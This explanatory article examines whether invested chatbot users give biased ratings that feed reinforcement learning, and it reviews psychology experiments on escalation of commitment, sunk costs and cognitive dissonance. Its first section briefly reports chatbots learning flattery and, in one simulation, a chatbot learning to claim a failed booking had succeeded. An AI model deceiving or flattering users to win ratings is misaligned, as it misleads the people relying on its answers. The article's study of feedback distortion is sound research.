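# Commitment bias in feedback from invested AI users

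## How user ratings train chatbots, and what it means to be invested in one

Commitment bias is the tendency to judge something more favourably than the evidence warrants because one has chosen it, backed it or invested in it. Most research on it is in psychology and concerns people's judgments of employees, groups, beliefs and purchases. It matters for artificial intelligence because the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini invite users to rate answers and use some of those ratings in training. If people who have put years, money or feeling into a chatbot tend to overlook its mistakes, their ratings could train later versions to repeat them.

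Suppose a man and a woman ask the same chatbot how long they have to appeal a tax assessment. The right answer for both is 30 days, but the chatbot firmly tells them 60 and doesn't suggest checking. The man, who opened his account this week, clicks thumbs-down, while the woman, who has paid for a subscription for two years, clicks thumbs-up. Commitment bias is one possible reason for her rating, but there are others, and telling them apart takes some care.

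### From a click to a trained model

A chatbot starts out as a large language model (LLM), a program that a company has trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains it further to give useful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this later stage. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

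People cannot score every response in a process of that size, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments. Often the judgments are comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the social chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use a standard formula for such data, the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

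P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the 30-day answer scores 2 and the 60-day answer scores 1, the formula gives a rater about a 73% chance of picking the 30-day answer. Training shifts the scores so that the choices raters actually made become more probable.

The subscriber's thumbs-up does not fit this formula, because she saw only one answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out that free feedback from users is generally unpaired and needs other methods. One is to train a model that predicts the click. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta AI, a general chatbot whose users can attach a heart to a message and do so for roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearts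 among them to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. Every answer without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user had disliked it, found it ordinary or never thought of clicking.

Such a dataset would count a heart from the subscriber as a success. The label would not record that the deadline was wrong, and the reward model is unlikely to correct the error, because Han and colleagues found theirs poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

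The researchers in the same project then used the scores to train the chatbot. It wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, and they trained it on the one with the best score. They used three reward models, one for hearts and two, for helpfulness and safety, built on the judgments of paid experts. When they weighted hearts at 0.3, helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, users in a live trial gave 28% more hearts than users of a version trained without the hearts signal. So the clicks of a small minority changed how the chatbot answered everyone who used the new version.

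Ratings can also matter after training, when a company chooses between finished models. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and their patterns of use. This testing contributed to the public release of a flattering update in April 2025, which OpenAI later withdrew. Han and colleagues propose a check that needs no live users. They ran ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the predicted rate of hearts with the change they had seen in live trials. The correlation was 0.95, which they argue is high enough to help decide which versions to release.

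Some companies train their models on users' behaviour without asking for ratings. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes programming tools, turns users' ordinary behaviour into reward signals and releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks, among other things, whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. A programmer who puts up with a faulty edit may therefore produce much the same signals as one who is pleased with a good edit.

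### Users and paid raters

A paid rater would judge the 60-day answer as part of a job. Companies hire raters, give them guidelines and ask them to score or compare responses, and the raters usually have no stake in the product. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had raters answer set questions about a response, rank pairs of responses and rewrite bad ones. In one experiment, three raters judged each pair independently, which let the researchers separate agreed judgments from disputed ones. The subscriber's rating can't be checked this way because no one else rates the same answer.

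Nie and colleagues used the paid raters' preferences as their main reward and user signals only as an extra score for choosing which candidate answers to train on. They had found several distortions in the clicks, though they did not list users' investment as one of them. Users tended not to click when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and to click once they had a concrete answer. They often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative clicks also varied a great deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answers.

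User ratings also have advantages. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters apply researchers' guidelines, which may not match what ordinary users want. Williams and colleagues note that user data cost nothing and that satisfied users are good for business. In the tax example, a careful paid rater is probably more likely to look up the deadline, but the two users can better judge whether the answer was useful to them.

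The largest companies have only partly disclosed how they divide the work between the two groups. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, current in August 2026, clicking a thumbs button may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. OpenAI excludes business customers by default, which leaves individuals as the main source of such clicks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on data from user interactions and lists the thumbs buttons as one way chats may enter training. It also lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but does not specify whose preferences they are. Google's trained reviewers check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful responses and suggest better ones, according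 to a question-and-answer section dated August 2026 on the same page as the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Specially trained teams also review the feedback that users send in.

No company states in these documents how much weight user ratings carry in training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Human feedback here includes both paid raters and users, so the users' share remains unknown.

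In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic promises to separate feedback from the user's ID before using it, and not to combine it with that person's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. These protections are sensible, but unless a company stores the age of the account in some other way, the people who train the model cannot tell a two-year subscriber's rating from a newcomer's.

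### What counts as investment

An invested user is someone who has put substantial time, money, effort, reputation or feeling into one AI system. The subscriber in the example has spent money and probably time, though a person can pay for two years and rarely use the system. Effort means the work of making the system suit her, such as refining prompts, writing standing instructions, setting up a custom style and learning to phrase questions in ways that get good answers. She would lose much of that work if she moved to a competitor.

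A user invests her reputation in a chatbot when she recommends it to colleagues or defends it in public, since its failures then reflect on her judgment. Some people also invest emotionally, becoming attached to a chatbot they treat as a friend or partner. A person can become attached without paying for a subscription, and someone who persuaded an entire office to adopt a chatbot may feel no affection for it. Studies should treat these forms of investment separately because they may have different effects.

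Companies' own data seldom include a direct measure of how invested a user is. The nearest common measure is tenure, the time since a person signed up. An Economic Index report on how people learn to use Claude (Anthropic, 2026) defines high-tenure users as those who signed up at least six months earlier. That group includes both devoted daily users and people who opened an account, forgot about it and came back last week.

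An invested user can still be unbiased. If the chatbot has served the subscriber well for two years, the evidence supports a good opinion of it. She shows commitment bias only if her judgment is more favourable than the evidence warrants and her investment is the cause.

### A claim that a test could refute

The claim that matters for training is that an invested user reports a failure less often than a comparable uninvested user who sees the same failure. Reporting means marking the response as bad, with a thumbs-down or whatever else the system offers. Silence and a thumbs-up both count as not reporting, although they can affect training differently. Two users are comparable if they have roughly the same knowledge of tax, the same amount to lose from a missed deadline, and the same general tendency to click feedback buttons.

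A user has to notice a failure before reporting it, so the rate of reporting is a product:

P(report) = P(notice) × P(report, once noticed)

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to separate noticing an error from reporting it. If 60 of 100 new users notice the wrong deadline and half of those report it, the company receives 30 reports. If only 20 of 100 comparable subscribers report it, perhaps 40 noticed and half of them reported it, or perhaps 60 noticed, as among the new users, and only a third reported it. The company receives 20 reports in either case, but inattention and reluctance would probably need different remedies.

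The claim would be wrong if both groups reported failures at the same rate, or if invested users reported more. They could report more because someone who relies on a chatbot every day has good reason to want it fixed and may have learned from long experience where it goes wrong. A test should also include correct answers, to distinguish subscribers who overlook failures from lenient ones who rate everything a little higher, the 30-day answer as much as the 60-day one.

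### Five explanations for the subscriber's thumbs-up

The subscriber may simply not have noticed that the deadline was wrong, as could happen to someone with no investment in the chatbot. Williams and colleagues list limited knowledge as one reason users reward bad responses. In their simulation of this, a chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The users were language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people are fooled this way. The subscriber's oversight counts as commitment bias only if her investment made her less watchful. That is hard to distinguish from ordinary learned trust, since someone who has received fifty correct dates from a chatbot may reasonably skip checking the next one.

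Or she may have noticed the error and not reported it. She might have told herself that she had phrased the question badly, or that everyone gets tax deadlines wrong. If she makes such excuses for this chatbot because of what she has put into it, and would not make them for another, that is commitment bias too. But users often leave errors unreported for more ordinary reasons. An experienced user may have found that typing "check that again" gets her a right answer faster than pressing a rating button.

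The remaining explanations involve no commitment bias. One is that she really does get more out of the system. The deadline was wrong, but the same conversation may have produced an excellent draft of her appeal, and she may have been rating the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues saw something similar in their data, where reward models built on user signals gave too much weight to satisfaction with earlier turns. There is also evidence that experienced users get better results. In a sample from February 2026, Anthropic found high-tenure users about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 after also controlling for factors such as the model and the country. Claude judged success instead of the users, so the measurement doesn't depend directly on how generously they rate. Their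 generosity may still have some effect, since Claude could take a user's thanks for a wrong answer as a sign that the conversation went well.

Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone's judgment changing. If 100 people joined two years ago, 40 of them strict about errors, and 30 of the strict ones have since left in annoyance, only 10 of the remaining 70 are strict. That is 14%, compared with 40% of this week's new users if the newcomers resemble the original group, so the older users seem more forgiving. Han and colleagues found a sign of such departures among new users of Meta AI, where a first-day thumbs-down ratio that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Anthropic warns of the same problem in its own figures, which exclude people who signed up a year earlier and then quit.

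Finally, she may have liked being flattered, if the chatbot opened by telling her that her case sounded strong and that she was wise to appeal. People can enjoy that on their first day, and Williams and colleagues list a taste for validation among the ordinary flaws of user feedback. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially distorting users' beliefs or choices also drew more approval than average. A general liking for flattery explains her thumbs-up, but it doesn't explain why the new user didn't give one too, unless the chatbot flattered her more. It might have, because many chatbots remember past conversations. OpenAI reported that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The subscriber had two years of stored conversations, so she and the new user may not have been rating the same answer.

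## Experiments on rating something one has chosen or backed

The subscriber who approved of the wrong tax deadline had picked her chatbot and stayed with it for two years. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied people in a comparable position who had picked business investments or employees. The early experiments measured how people spent money, and later ones measured ratings, which are closer to what a chatbot company collects.

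### Spending more on a failing choice

Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) is the founding study of escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue or increase support for a chosen course after it has gone badly. Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get $10 million for development. The others read that another executive had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money while the other did the opposite. Finally, the students divided a further $20 million between the two.

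Students who had made the first decision and seen it fail gave the same division $13.07 million on average, while those whose decision had succeeded gave it $9.18 million. When someone else had made the first decision, the averages were $9.43 million after a failure and $8.35 million after a success. Students responsible for the first decision therefore gave an average of $3.9 million more after a failure than after a success, while the other students gave only $1.1 million more.

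Many experiments followed, and in 2012 Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, on what makes people escalate. Attempts to repeat Staw's own experiment have been less successful. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran it in Polish with 365 people and found no sign of the effect. Participants put more money into whichever product had done well, regardless of who had made the first decision. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's and gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

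Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their choice. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because explaining a choice also helps people remember the information behind it. If writing the justification committed Staw's students to their choice, they may be more like a user who has argued for a chatbot in front of colleagues than one who quietly renews a subscription.

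Other replications have had mixed results. For *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the failed Polish replication and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's findings.

Related research concerns sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. In *The psychology of sunk cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly assigned buyers of season tickets for a university theatre to pay full price or a discounted price. The full-price buyers went to about 4.1 of the first five plays and the discount buyers to about 3.3. The difference faded in the second half of the season, which suggests that a payment affects behaviour less after some months. The effect may last longer for chatbot subscribers,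 who pay again every month.

More recent experiments support the effect better for money and possessions than for mental work. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work at a task to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a better one, and 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers attributed about a third of this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three older studies of people's dislike of waste and replicated two of them. Soman's 2001 experiments, which Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) revisit in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, found a weaker sunk cost effect for time than for money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe an open dispute over whether mental effort produces sunk cost effects at all, after a series of direct replications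 failed. So the subscriber's monthly fee may influence her more than the evenings she spent refining prompts, although none of these experiments involved chatbots.

These findings are about what people do next, and people can persist with something without thinking well of it. A theatregoer who attends because she paid may still tell her friends the play was dreadful. One of Staw's students might have sent money to the failing division because it seemed to need it more. Researchers had to ask people what they thought to learn whether commitment changes opinions.

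### Rating an employee one has promoted

In 1982, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman tested whether people rate an employee differently when they made the decision to promote that employee. They had 298 business students play the vice president of a retail chain. One group read invented performance records for three candidates and promoted one to run a store. The other group learned that a predecessor had made the promotion. Both groups then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. They recommended rewards, judged the manager's potential and forecast the store's sales and profits.

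The students who had made the promotion themselves judged the manager more favourably on every measure. In the original statistics, given in Morrison's *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making* (2013), they rated the manager's promotion potential at 4.56 on average, compared with 3.87 among students who had not chosen the manager. They also recommended bigger raises and more holiday, and were less ready to demote the manager or lay them off. If the two groups were about equal in size, the statistics imply gaps of 0.27 to 0.47 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

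This comes close to the claim about chatbot users, because both groups saw the same failure and the people who had chosen the manager reacted more mildly. But this design makes it hard to separate the effect of choosing someone from the effect of thinking well of them. Students who promoted a candidate had compared three records and thought that one the best, while students who inherited the same manager might have preferred someone else. The choosers therefore probably began with a higher opinion of the manager, and the bad figures could have lowered both groups' opinions equally and still left the choosers' opinion higher. A user who compared three chatbots for a month before paying for one probably also began with a higher opinion of it.

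The experiment also had no correct rating for comparison. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2016) point out in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* that it therefore could not show whether the choosers were too generous or the others too severe.

In a 1988 study by Schoorman, supervisors at a large public-sector organisation rated their own employees. Some had played no part in hiring the person they rated, some had taken part and agreed with the decision, and some had taken part and disagreed. Supervisors who had agreed gave higher ratings than the uninvolved ones, and those who had disagreed gave lower ratings, although Angelovski and colleagues describe the second difference as weaker. The study shows that the pattern occurs at work as well as in classrooms. It can't establish the cause, because supervisors who favoured a candidate may have been right about that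 person or picked someone they would work well with. Nobody outside the organisation graded the employees independently.

### Lifting the chosen or lowering the rejected

A company mostly sees ratings of its own product, so it has more reason to worry about a bias that raises ratings of what people chose than about one that lowers ratings of what they turned down. The second bias could still matter when a company replaces a model users preferred with one they didn't ask for.

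In *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) tested how choosing or rejecting a job candidate affects later ratings of that person's performance. In a laboratory study, 210 participants played a supervisor and chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, each participant rated the performance of either the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or a third salesperson whose application they had never seen. Participants rated the chosen salesperson too highly but did not underrate the rejected one. The second finding is slightly less secure, because if both applications were impressive, a good first impression of the rejected candidate could have cancelled out a real penalty.

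Angelovski and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment. Each session had sixteen university students. Six job candidates filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, and five managers read the answers and each hired one candidate. Each manager also received a second candidate whom no manager had picked, and an employee who had been there from the start. The three employees then read a two-page business case and answered two open questions about it. The manager graded their answers from 0 to 100, knowing who had written them, and the employees shared 36 euros in proportion to their grades. Afterwards, unlike in the earlier experiments, outside graders marked all the answers without knowing which employee was which. These graders were three academics with experience of marking such work.

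In the basic version, managers earned 12 euros whatever grades they gave. In a second version, they also did the case themselves before grading. In a third, they earned more the closer their grades came to the blind graders' average. Each version had 30 managers. The table gives the manager's mean grade minus the blind graders' mean grade, in points out of 100, calculated from the averages Angelovski and colleagues report.

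| Version | Employee the manager hired | Employee the manager rejected | Employee already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | +16.0 | +6.1 | +5.1 |
| Manager also did the task | +6.3 | +3.2 | +11.8 |
| Pay for accuracy | +7.3 | +2.2 | +11.0 |

Managers graded everyone more generously than the experts did, which is ordinary leniency. With fixed pay, they were also far more generous to the person they had hired, whose work the experts considered no better than the others'. To remove the general leniency, the researchers compared each employee's share of the three grades' total. The hired employee got 35.7% from the managers and 32.0% from the experts (p = 0.017, one-tailed), a difference worth about 1.30 euros of the 36-euro pot. The managers gave the rejected employee a slightly smaller share than the experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

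In the other two versions, the extra generosity towards the hired employee disappeared. With pay for accuracy, the managers gave that employee 36.4% of the total and the experts gave 36.5%. Angelovski and colleagues conclude that the bias turned negative, because the rejected employee got a smaller share from the managers than from the experts. With pay for accuracy, the managers gave the rejected employee 28.5% and the experts gave 32.4% (p = 0.010). When managers had done the task, the shares were 29.6% and 32.2% (p = 0.075).

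The raw grades suggest a milder interpretation. Even in these versions, managers graded the rejected employee slightly higher than the experts did. That employee's share fell because managers were more generous to the other two, and most generous to the employee already in place, whom they had neither hired nor rejected. A simple wish to defend one's choice does not explain why that employee benefited most. With 30 managers in each version, some of the differences between versions may also be due to chance.

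When the employees graded each other, those who had been in place from the start also favoured the manager's pick, although they had chosen nobody. With fixed pay, they gave the hired colleague an average of 67 and the rejected one 53, while the blind graders rated the two equally. Angelovski and colleagues suggest that the employees conformed, taking the manager's decision as a sign of quality. If so, some of the managers' own generosity might come from knowing that someone was hired, not from having done the hiring. An office worker whose employer has adopted a chatbot could likewise rate it generously without being invested in it.

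### Overlooking bad results or discounting them

*The Moderating Role of Interpersonal Affect* (Siqueira and Lucena, 2022) describes three reasons, proposed by Bazerman and colleagues, why people might give higher ratings to what they chose. They may pay more attention to information that favours their choice. They may consider all the information but give the favourable part more weight. Or they may privately judge the performance to be poor but still rate it well to avoid contradicting themselves in public. The first would make chatbot users less likely to notice a failure, and the other two would make them less likely to report one they had noticed.

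In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance*, Kramer and Maas (2020) used eye tracking to test the first explanation. Participants played a manager and were told that they had advised either for or against an employee's promotion. They then rated the employee from a scorecard of favourable and unfavourable performance measures. Those who had advised for the promotion gave higher ratings, but both groups spent the same proportion of their viewing time on the favourable measures, and that proportion was unrelated to the rating a person gave. There was no neutral group, so the difference could mean that supporting the promotion raised ratings, that opposing it lowered them, or both.

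This suggests that people saw the bad figures and discounted them. The experiment tells us more about the subscriber who knows that the chatbot's answer is wrong than about the one who never suspects it. A scorecard shows a manager which results were poor, but nothing in the chatbot's answer marked the 60-day deadline as wrong. A user would have to doubt the deadline or look it up, and eye movements over a scorecard reveal little about whether commitment makes people less inclined to check.

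Padgett (1988) provides evidence that the last explanation, a rating kinder than the rater's real opinion, occurs in workplaces. The study compared supervisors' private evaluations of employees with the official ones on file. The gap depended partly on how free supervisors felt to be honest and how they expected the employee to react. Padgett was studying distortion in general, and the supervisors had not necessarily hired the people they rated. Still, some of the generosity in Schoorman's organisation could have been tact.

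### Studies that found no bias, or the reverse

Siqueira and Lucena used a scorecard task based on Kramer and Maas's with 200 management professionals and academics in Brazil. The scorecard covered eight measures of a store manager's work, four above target and four below. Two groups read that they had strongly recommended the manager for his job, and rated him 63 and 65 out of 100 on average. A third group read that someone else had promoted him, and rated him 57. Both differences were in the direction that escalation bias predicts, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.13), and the researchers concluded that there was no such bias. With around 60 to 80 people in each group and widely varying ratings, the study could easily have missed a bias of the size that Bazerman and colleagues found.

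Participants who had recommended the man put his chance of a further promotion at 67% on average if they read that colleagues described him as pleasant and helpful, and at 30% if they read that colleagues described him as arrogant and rude. Rudeness is a fair reason not to promote someone, so this gap is not clearly a bias, but it suggests that a past recommendation does little to offset dislike.

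Morrison's master's thesis describes an experiment in which 170 participants, nearly half of them with doctorates, read three job applications. Applicants A and B were almost identical, and C was plainly unqualified. Some participants recommended an applicant and the rest had no say, but A was hired in every case. Participants then read five reports in which A's conduct went from excellent to terrible. After each report, they rated A out of 7 and chose an action on a scale from 1 (firing) to 7 (promotion with a bonus).

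After the first, glowing report, people who had recommended A gave slightly higher ratings than people with no say, 6.78 against 6.58. By the fourth report they wanted harsher action taken over the poor work, with a mean of 2.08 against 2.57, and by the fifth the means were 1.20 and 1.61. These two gaps are about 0.56 and 0.74 standard deviations, larger than any in Bazerman and colleagues' figures and in the opposite direction. The two groups' performance ratings did not differ significantly at that stage.

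Participants who had recommended B and received A were also harsher at the end than people with no say, so the effect seems to come from being consulted rather than from having backed A. Morrison suggests that people play down a small gap between what they expected and what they got but exaggerate a large one, and that those who had put thought into the hire had expected more. This explanation came after the results were in. The thesis also contains so many statistical tests that some would come out positive by chance, and choosing between two near-identical applicants may not commit anyone to much. Still, the pattern is plausible for chatbots. A loyal user might forgive a clumsy paragraph but be angrier than a newcomer about a deadline the chatbot made up.

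### How far a chatbot user resembles a manager

Colleagues usually know which manager made a hire, so a poor appraisal of the new employee reflects on that manager. A subscriber's thumbs-up is private, and nobody will ask them to defend it. Any part of the bias that comes from saving face should therefore be weaker in thumbs-up ratings, except perhaps among people who have promoted the product to others. But saving face cannot be the whole explanation, since students in Bazerman and colleagues' classroom favoured imaginary managers whose success could not improve anyone's reputation at work.

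A manager's rating also has consequences, which give the manager more reason to defend a decision but also more reason to be accurate. In the experiment by Angelovski and colleagues, managers favoured the people they had hired when accuracy earned them nothing, but not when it earned them money. Chatbot companies do not pay users for accurate ratings, so their situation is closer to the version in which the favouritism appeared.

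Most of these experiments left plenty of room for opinion. The business case had no right answer, and the Brazilian scorecard was half good and half bad by design. In Morrison's later reports, where the employee's failings were beyond dispute, people who had backed the employee showed no leniency. Bazerman and colleagues did find leniency despite poor results, but a store's bad figures can have many causes besides its manager. These findings suggest, though no one has tested it here, that commitment would distort ratings of advice, drafts and explanations more than ratings of factual errors that the user has recognised, such as a wrong tax deadline.

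The experiments also created commitment in minutes, with a questionnaire or a few sentences about the past, whereas the subscriber has had two years. More time could deepen her commitment, but it also gives her far more evidence. *Do First Impressions Last?* analysed records from minor league baseball in the United States and found that managers' first assessments of players were still associated with promotions at least six years later, even after controlling for performance. By then, the assessments no longer predicted performance. They did carry less weight as results accumulated. The person who promotes a player may not be the one who first assessed him, so the study shows how long an early opinion can last in an organisation, but not that anyone was defending a personal choice.

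The experiments required participants to give a rating, so a manager who was reluctant to criticise a hire still had to write down a number, and the researchers could see that it was too high. A chatbot user, however, can leave without rating anything. If commitment mainly makes people keep quiet about failures, the company would receive fewer thumbs-down clicks and have no inflated grade to compare with an expert's. None of these experiments measured how often people choose to say nothing.

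## Experiments on effort, choice and self-justification

Some of the managers in those experiments were too kind to the people they had hired. A well-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own actions. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, proposed that people want to get rid of this discomfort and often do so by changing their opinions. The theory covers effort as well as choice, so it would also apply to someone who never compared chatbots but spent many evenings getting one to work.

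### How an investment could lead to a kinder rating

Suppose the subscriber realised that the 60-day deadline was wrong and clicked thumbs-up anyway. If dissonance explains her click, several things had to happen in sequence, and researchers can test each one.

| Step | The subscriber | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | She freely chose the chatbot and has put two years into it | People who felt free to choose change their opinions more than people who had no choice |
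| Conflict | Her effort makes little sense if the chatbot is unreliable | An error she misses has no effect, because she has nothing to explain away |
| Discomfort | She feels uneasy about the wrong deadline | People report feeling tense or torn |
| Change of opinion | She decides that the answer was helpful on the whole | People think better of the thing than they did before |
| Rating | She clicks thumbs-up | The rating is sincere, so people give it in private as well as in public |

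The subscriber could also relieve her discomfort without thinking any better of the chatbot. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people played down the issue or denied responsibility. She might decide that the deadline hardly matters because she always appeals within a week, or she might cancel her subscription. A company would then hear nothing from her, or lose her ratings altogether. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) warn in *When Replication Fails* that so many ways to relieve discomfort could make the theory impossible to refute. A researcher who finds no change of opinion can always suppose that people dealt with the discomfort in some other way.

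### Valuing what took effort

In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to obtain or make. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about sex. Before joining, some had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened to a deliberately dull recording that she believed was the group in session, and rated the discussion. Total ratings averaged 97.6 among women who had read the explicit material, 81.8 among those who had read the milder words and 80.2 among those who had read nothing.

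A woman who has just been through an embarrassing test may rate a dull discussion highly because she is relieved, or because anything seems pleasant by comparison. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tested these explanations in 1966 using electric shocks. Some women took the shocks as a test for joining a group, and others as part of an unrelated experiment. Stronger shocks led to better ratings of a dull discussion only among the women who took them to join.

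These experiments avoid a selection problem that affects almost any study of real users. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that the women went through with the initiation whether it was severe or mild. If a quarter of the severe group had dropped out, the women who stayed would have been the keenest, which could have explained their high ratings. Chatbot users can quit at any time. Someone who has rewritten the same prompt twenty times probably thought well of the chatbot to begin with, so their high rating is weak evidence that the rewriting caused it.

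In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely studied effort using more everyday products and named the IKEA effect after the furniture company. In their first experiment, 52 people either assembled a plain IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. The builders liked the box more and offered an average of $0.78 for it, compared with $0.48 from the inspectors. In another experiment, people who folded origami figures offered $0.23 for their own work. Other people offered $0.05 for the same figures and $0.27 for figures that experts had folded.

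The builders all made the same plain box, so designing it to their own taste cannot explain why they valued it more. But a subscriber who has written standing instructions that make the chatbot brief and formal may get answers that suit her better than they would suit anyone else, and her higher rating may be fair.

Norton and colleagues also stopped some people before they had finished their boxes. Those people offered $0.59, while people who finished offered $1.46. Effort seems to have added much less value when the work was left unfinished, which would limit the effect among chatbot users. Someone who spends a weekend building a custom assistant may grow fond of it if it works, but may only be annoyed if it doesn't.

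Both lines of research began with small experiments, with 21 women per group in Aronson and Mills's study and about 26 people per group in the first box experiment. Sleegers and colleagues calculate that a comparison of two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, an average size for social psychology. Small experiments mostly reach statistical significance when they overestimate an effect, so the true effects may be smaller than these experiments found. The women in the initiation experiments also suffered embarrassment or pain, and the box builders worked with their hands, whereas writing prompts is mental work, for which even the sunk cost effect is disputed.

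### Arguing for something one does not believe

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith tested what happens when people act against their opinions. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The researchers then paid one group $1 and another $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were interesting. A third group was not asked to lie. Afterwards, the three groups of 20 students rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among students who had lied for $1, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20 and −0.45 among those who had not lied.

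The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, explains why the smaller payment should have the bigger effect. Twenty dollars is a good enough reason to lie. A student who lied for one dollar lacks that excuse and can feel more consistent by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad. By the same reasoning, a person who praises a chatbot to earn a large referral fee should feel less pressure to believe the praise than one who recommends it to colleagues for nothing.

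Researchers later varied choice instead of payment. In the induced-compliance design, students write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. The theory predicts that the first group will change their opinions more, because they cannot blame the experimenter. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper found such a difference, of 2.40 standard deviations, with only ten students in each group. A later meta-analysis of such studies found an average effect of 0.81.

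Vaidis and colleagues repeated the design, with some improvements, in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main comparison of opinions. In most laboratories, two groups had five minutes to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. One group felt free to refuse, and the other felt less free. A third group freely wrote about other policies the university should look into. Most students had given their opinion of the fee increase at least a week earlier.

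| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of their freedom | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded of their freedom | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. The gap in support between the two groups that argued for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), which rules out an effect near the earlier estimates.

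Arguing for the policy did make students dislike it slightly less. Those who freely argued for it for five minutes ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about something else. In the survey data, arguing added about half a point on the nine-point scale, on top of the half point by which the third group also moved. The students still strongly opposed the increase.

Defenders of the theory objected to how the study varied choice. As Sleegers and colleagues report, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that students in the low-choice group placed their freedom near the middle of the scale. If both groups felt fairly free, both should have experienced dissonance, and the theory would predict little difference between them. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using each student's own report of freedom.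 Students who wrote against their opinions shifted those opinions only if they reported feeling highly free.

Sleegers and colleagues, who include several of the replicators, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in their low-choice groups and had still counted their results as support. They added that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who hates the idea of higher fees might both resent the task and refuse to budge, which would produce a correlation between the two answers without any dissonance. The poor quality of the earlier research also weakens the defenders' case. Sleegers and colleagues looked at 104 earlier studies, which averaged about 17 people per group, and found that none had been preregistered, meaning that no researcher had publicly fixed the analysis plan in advance.

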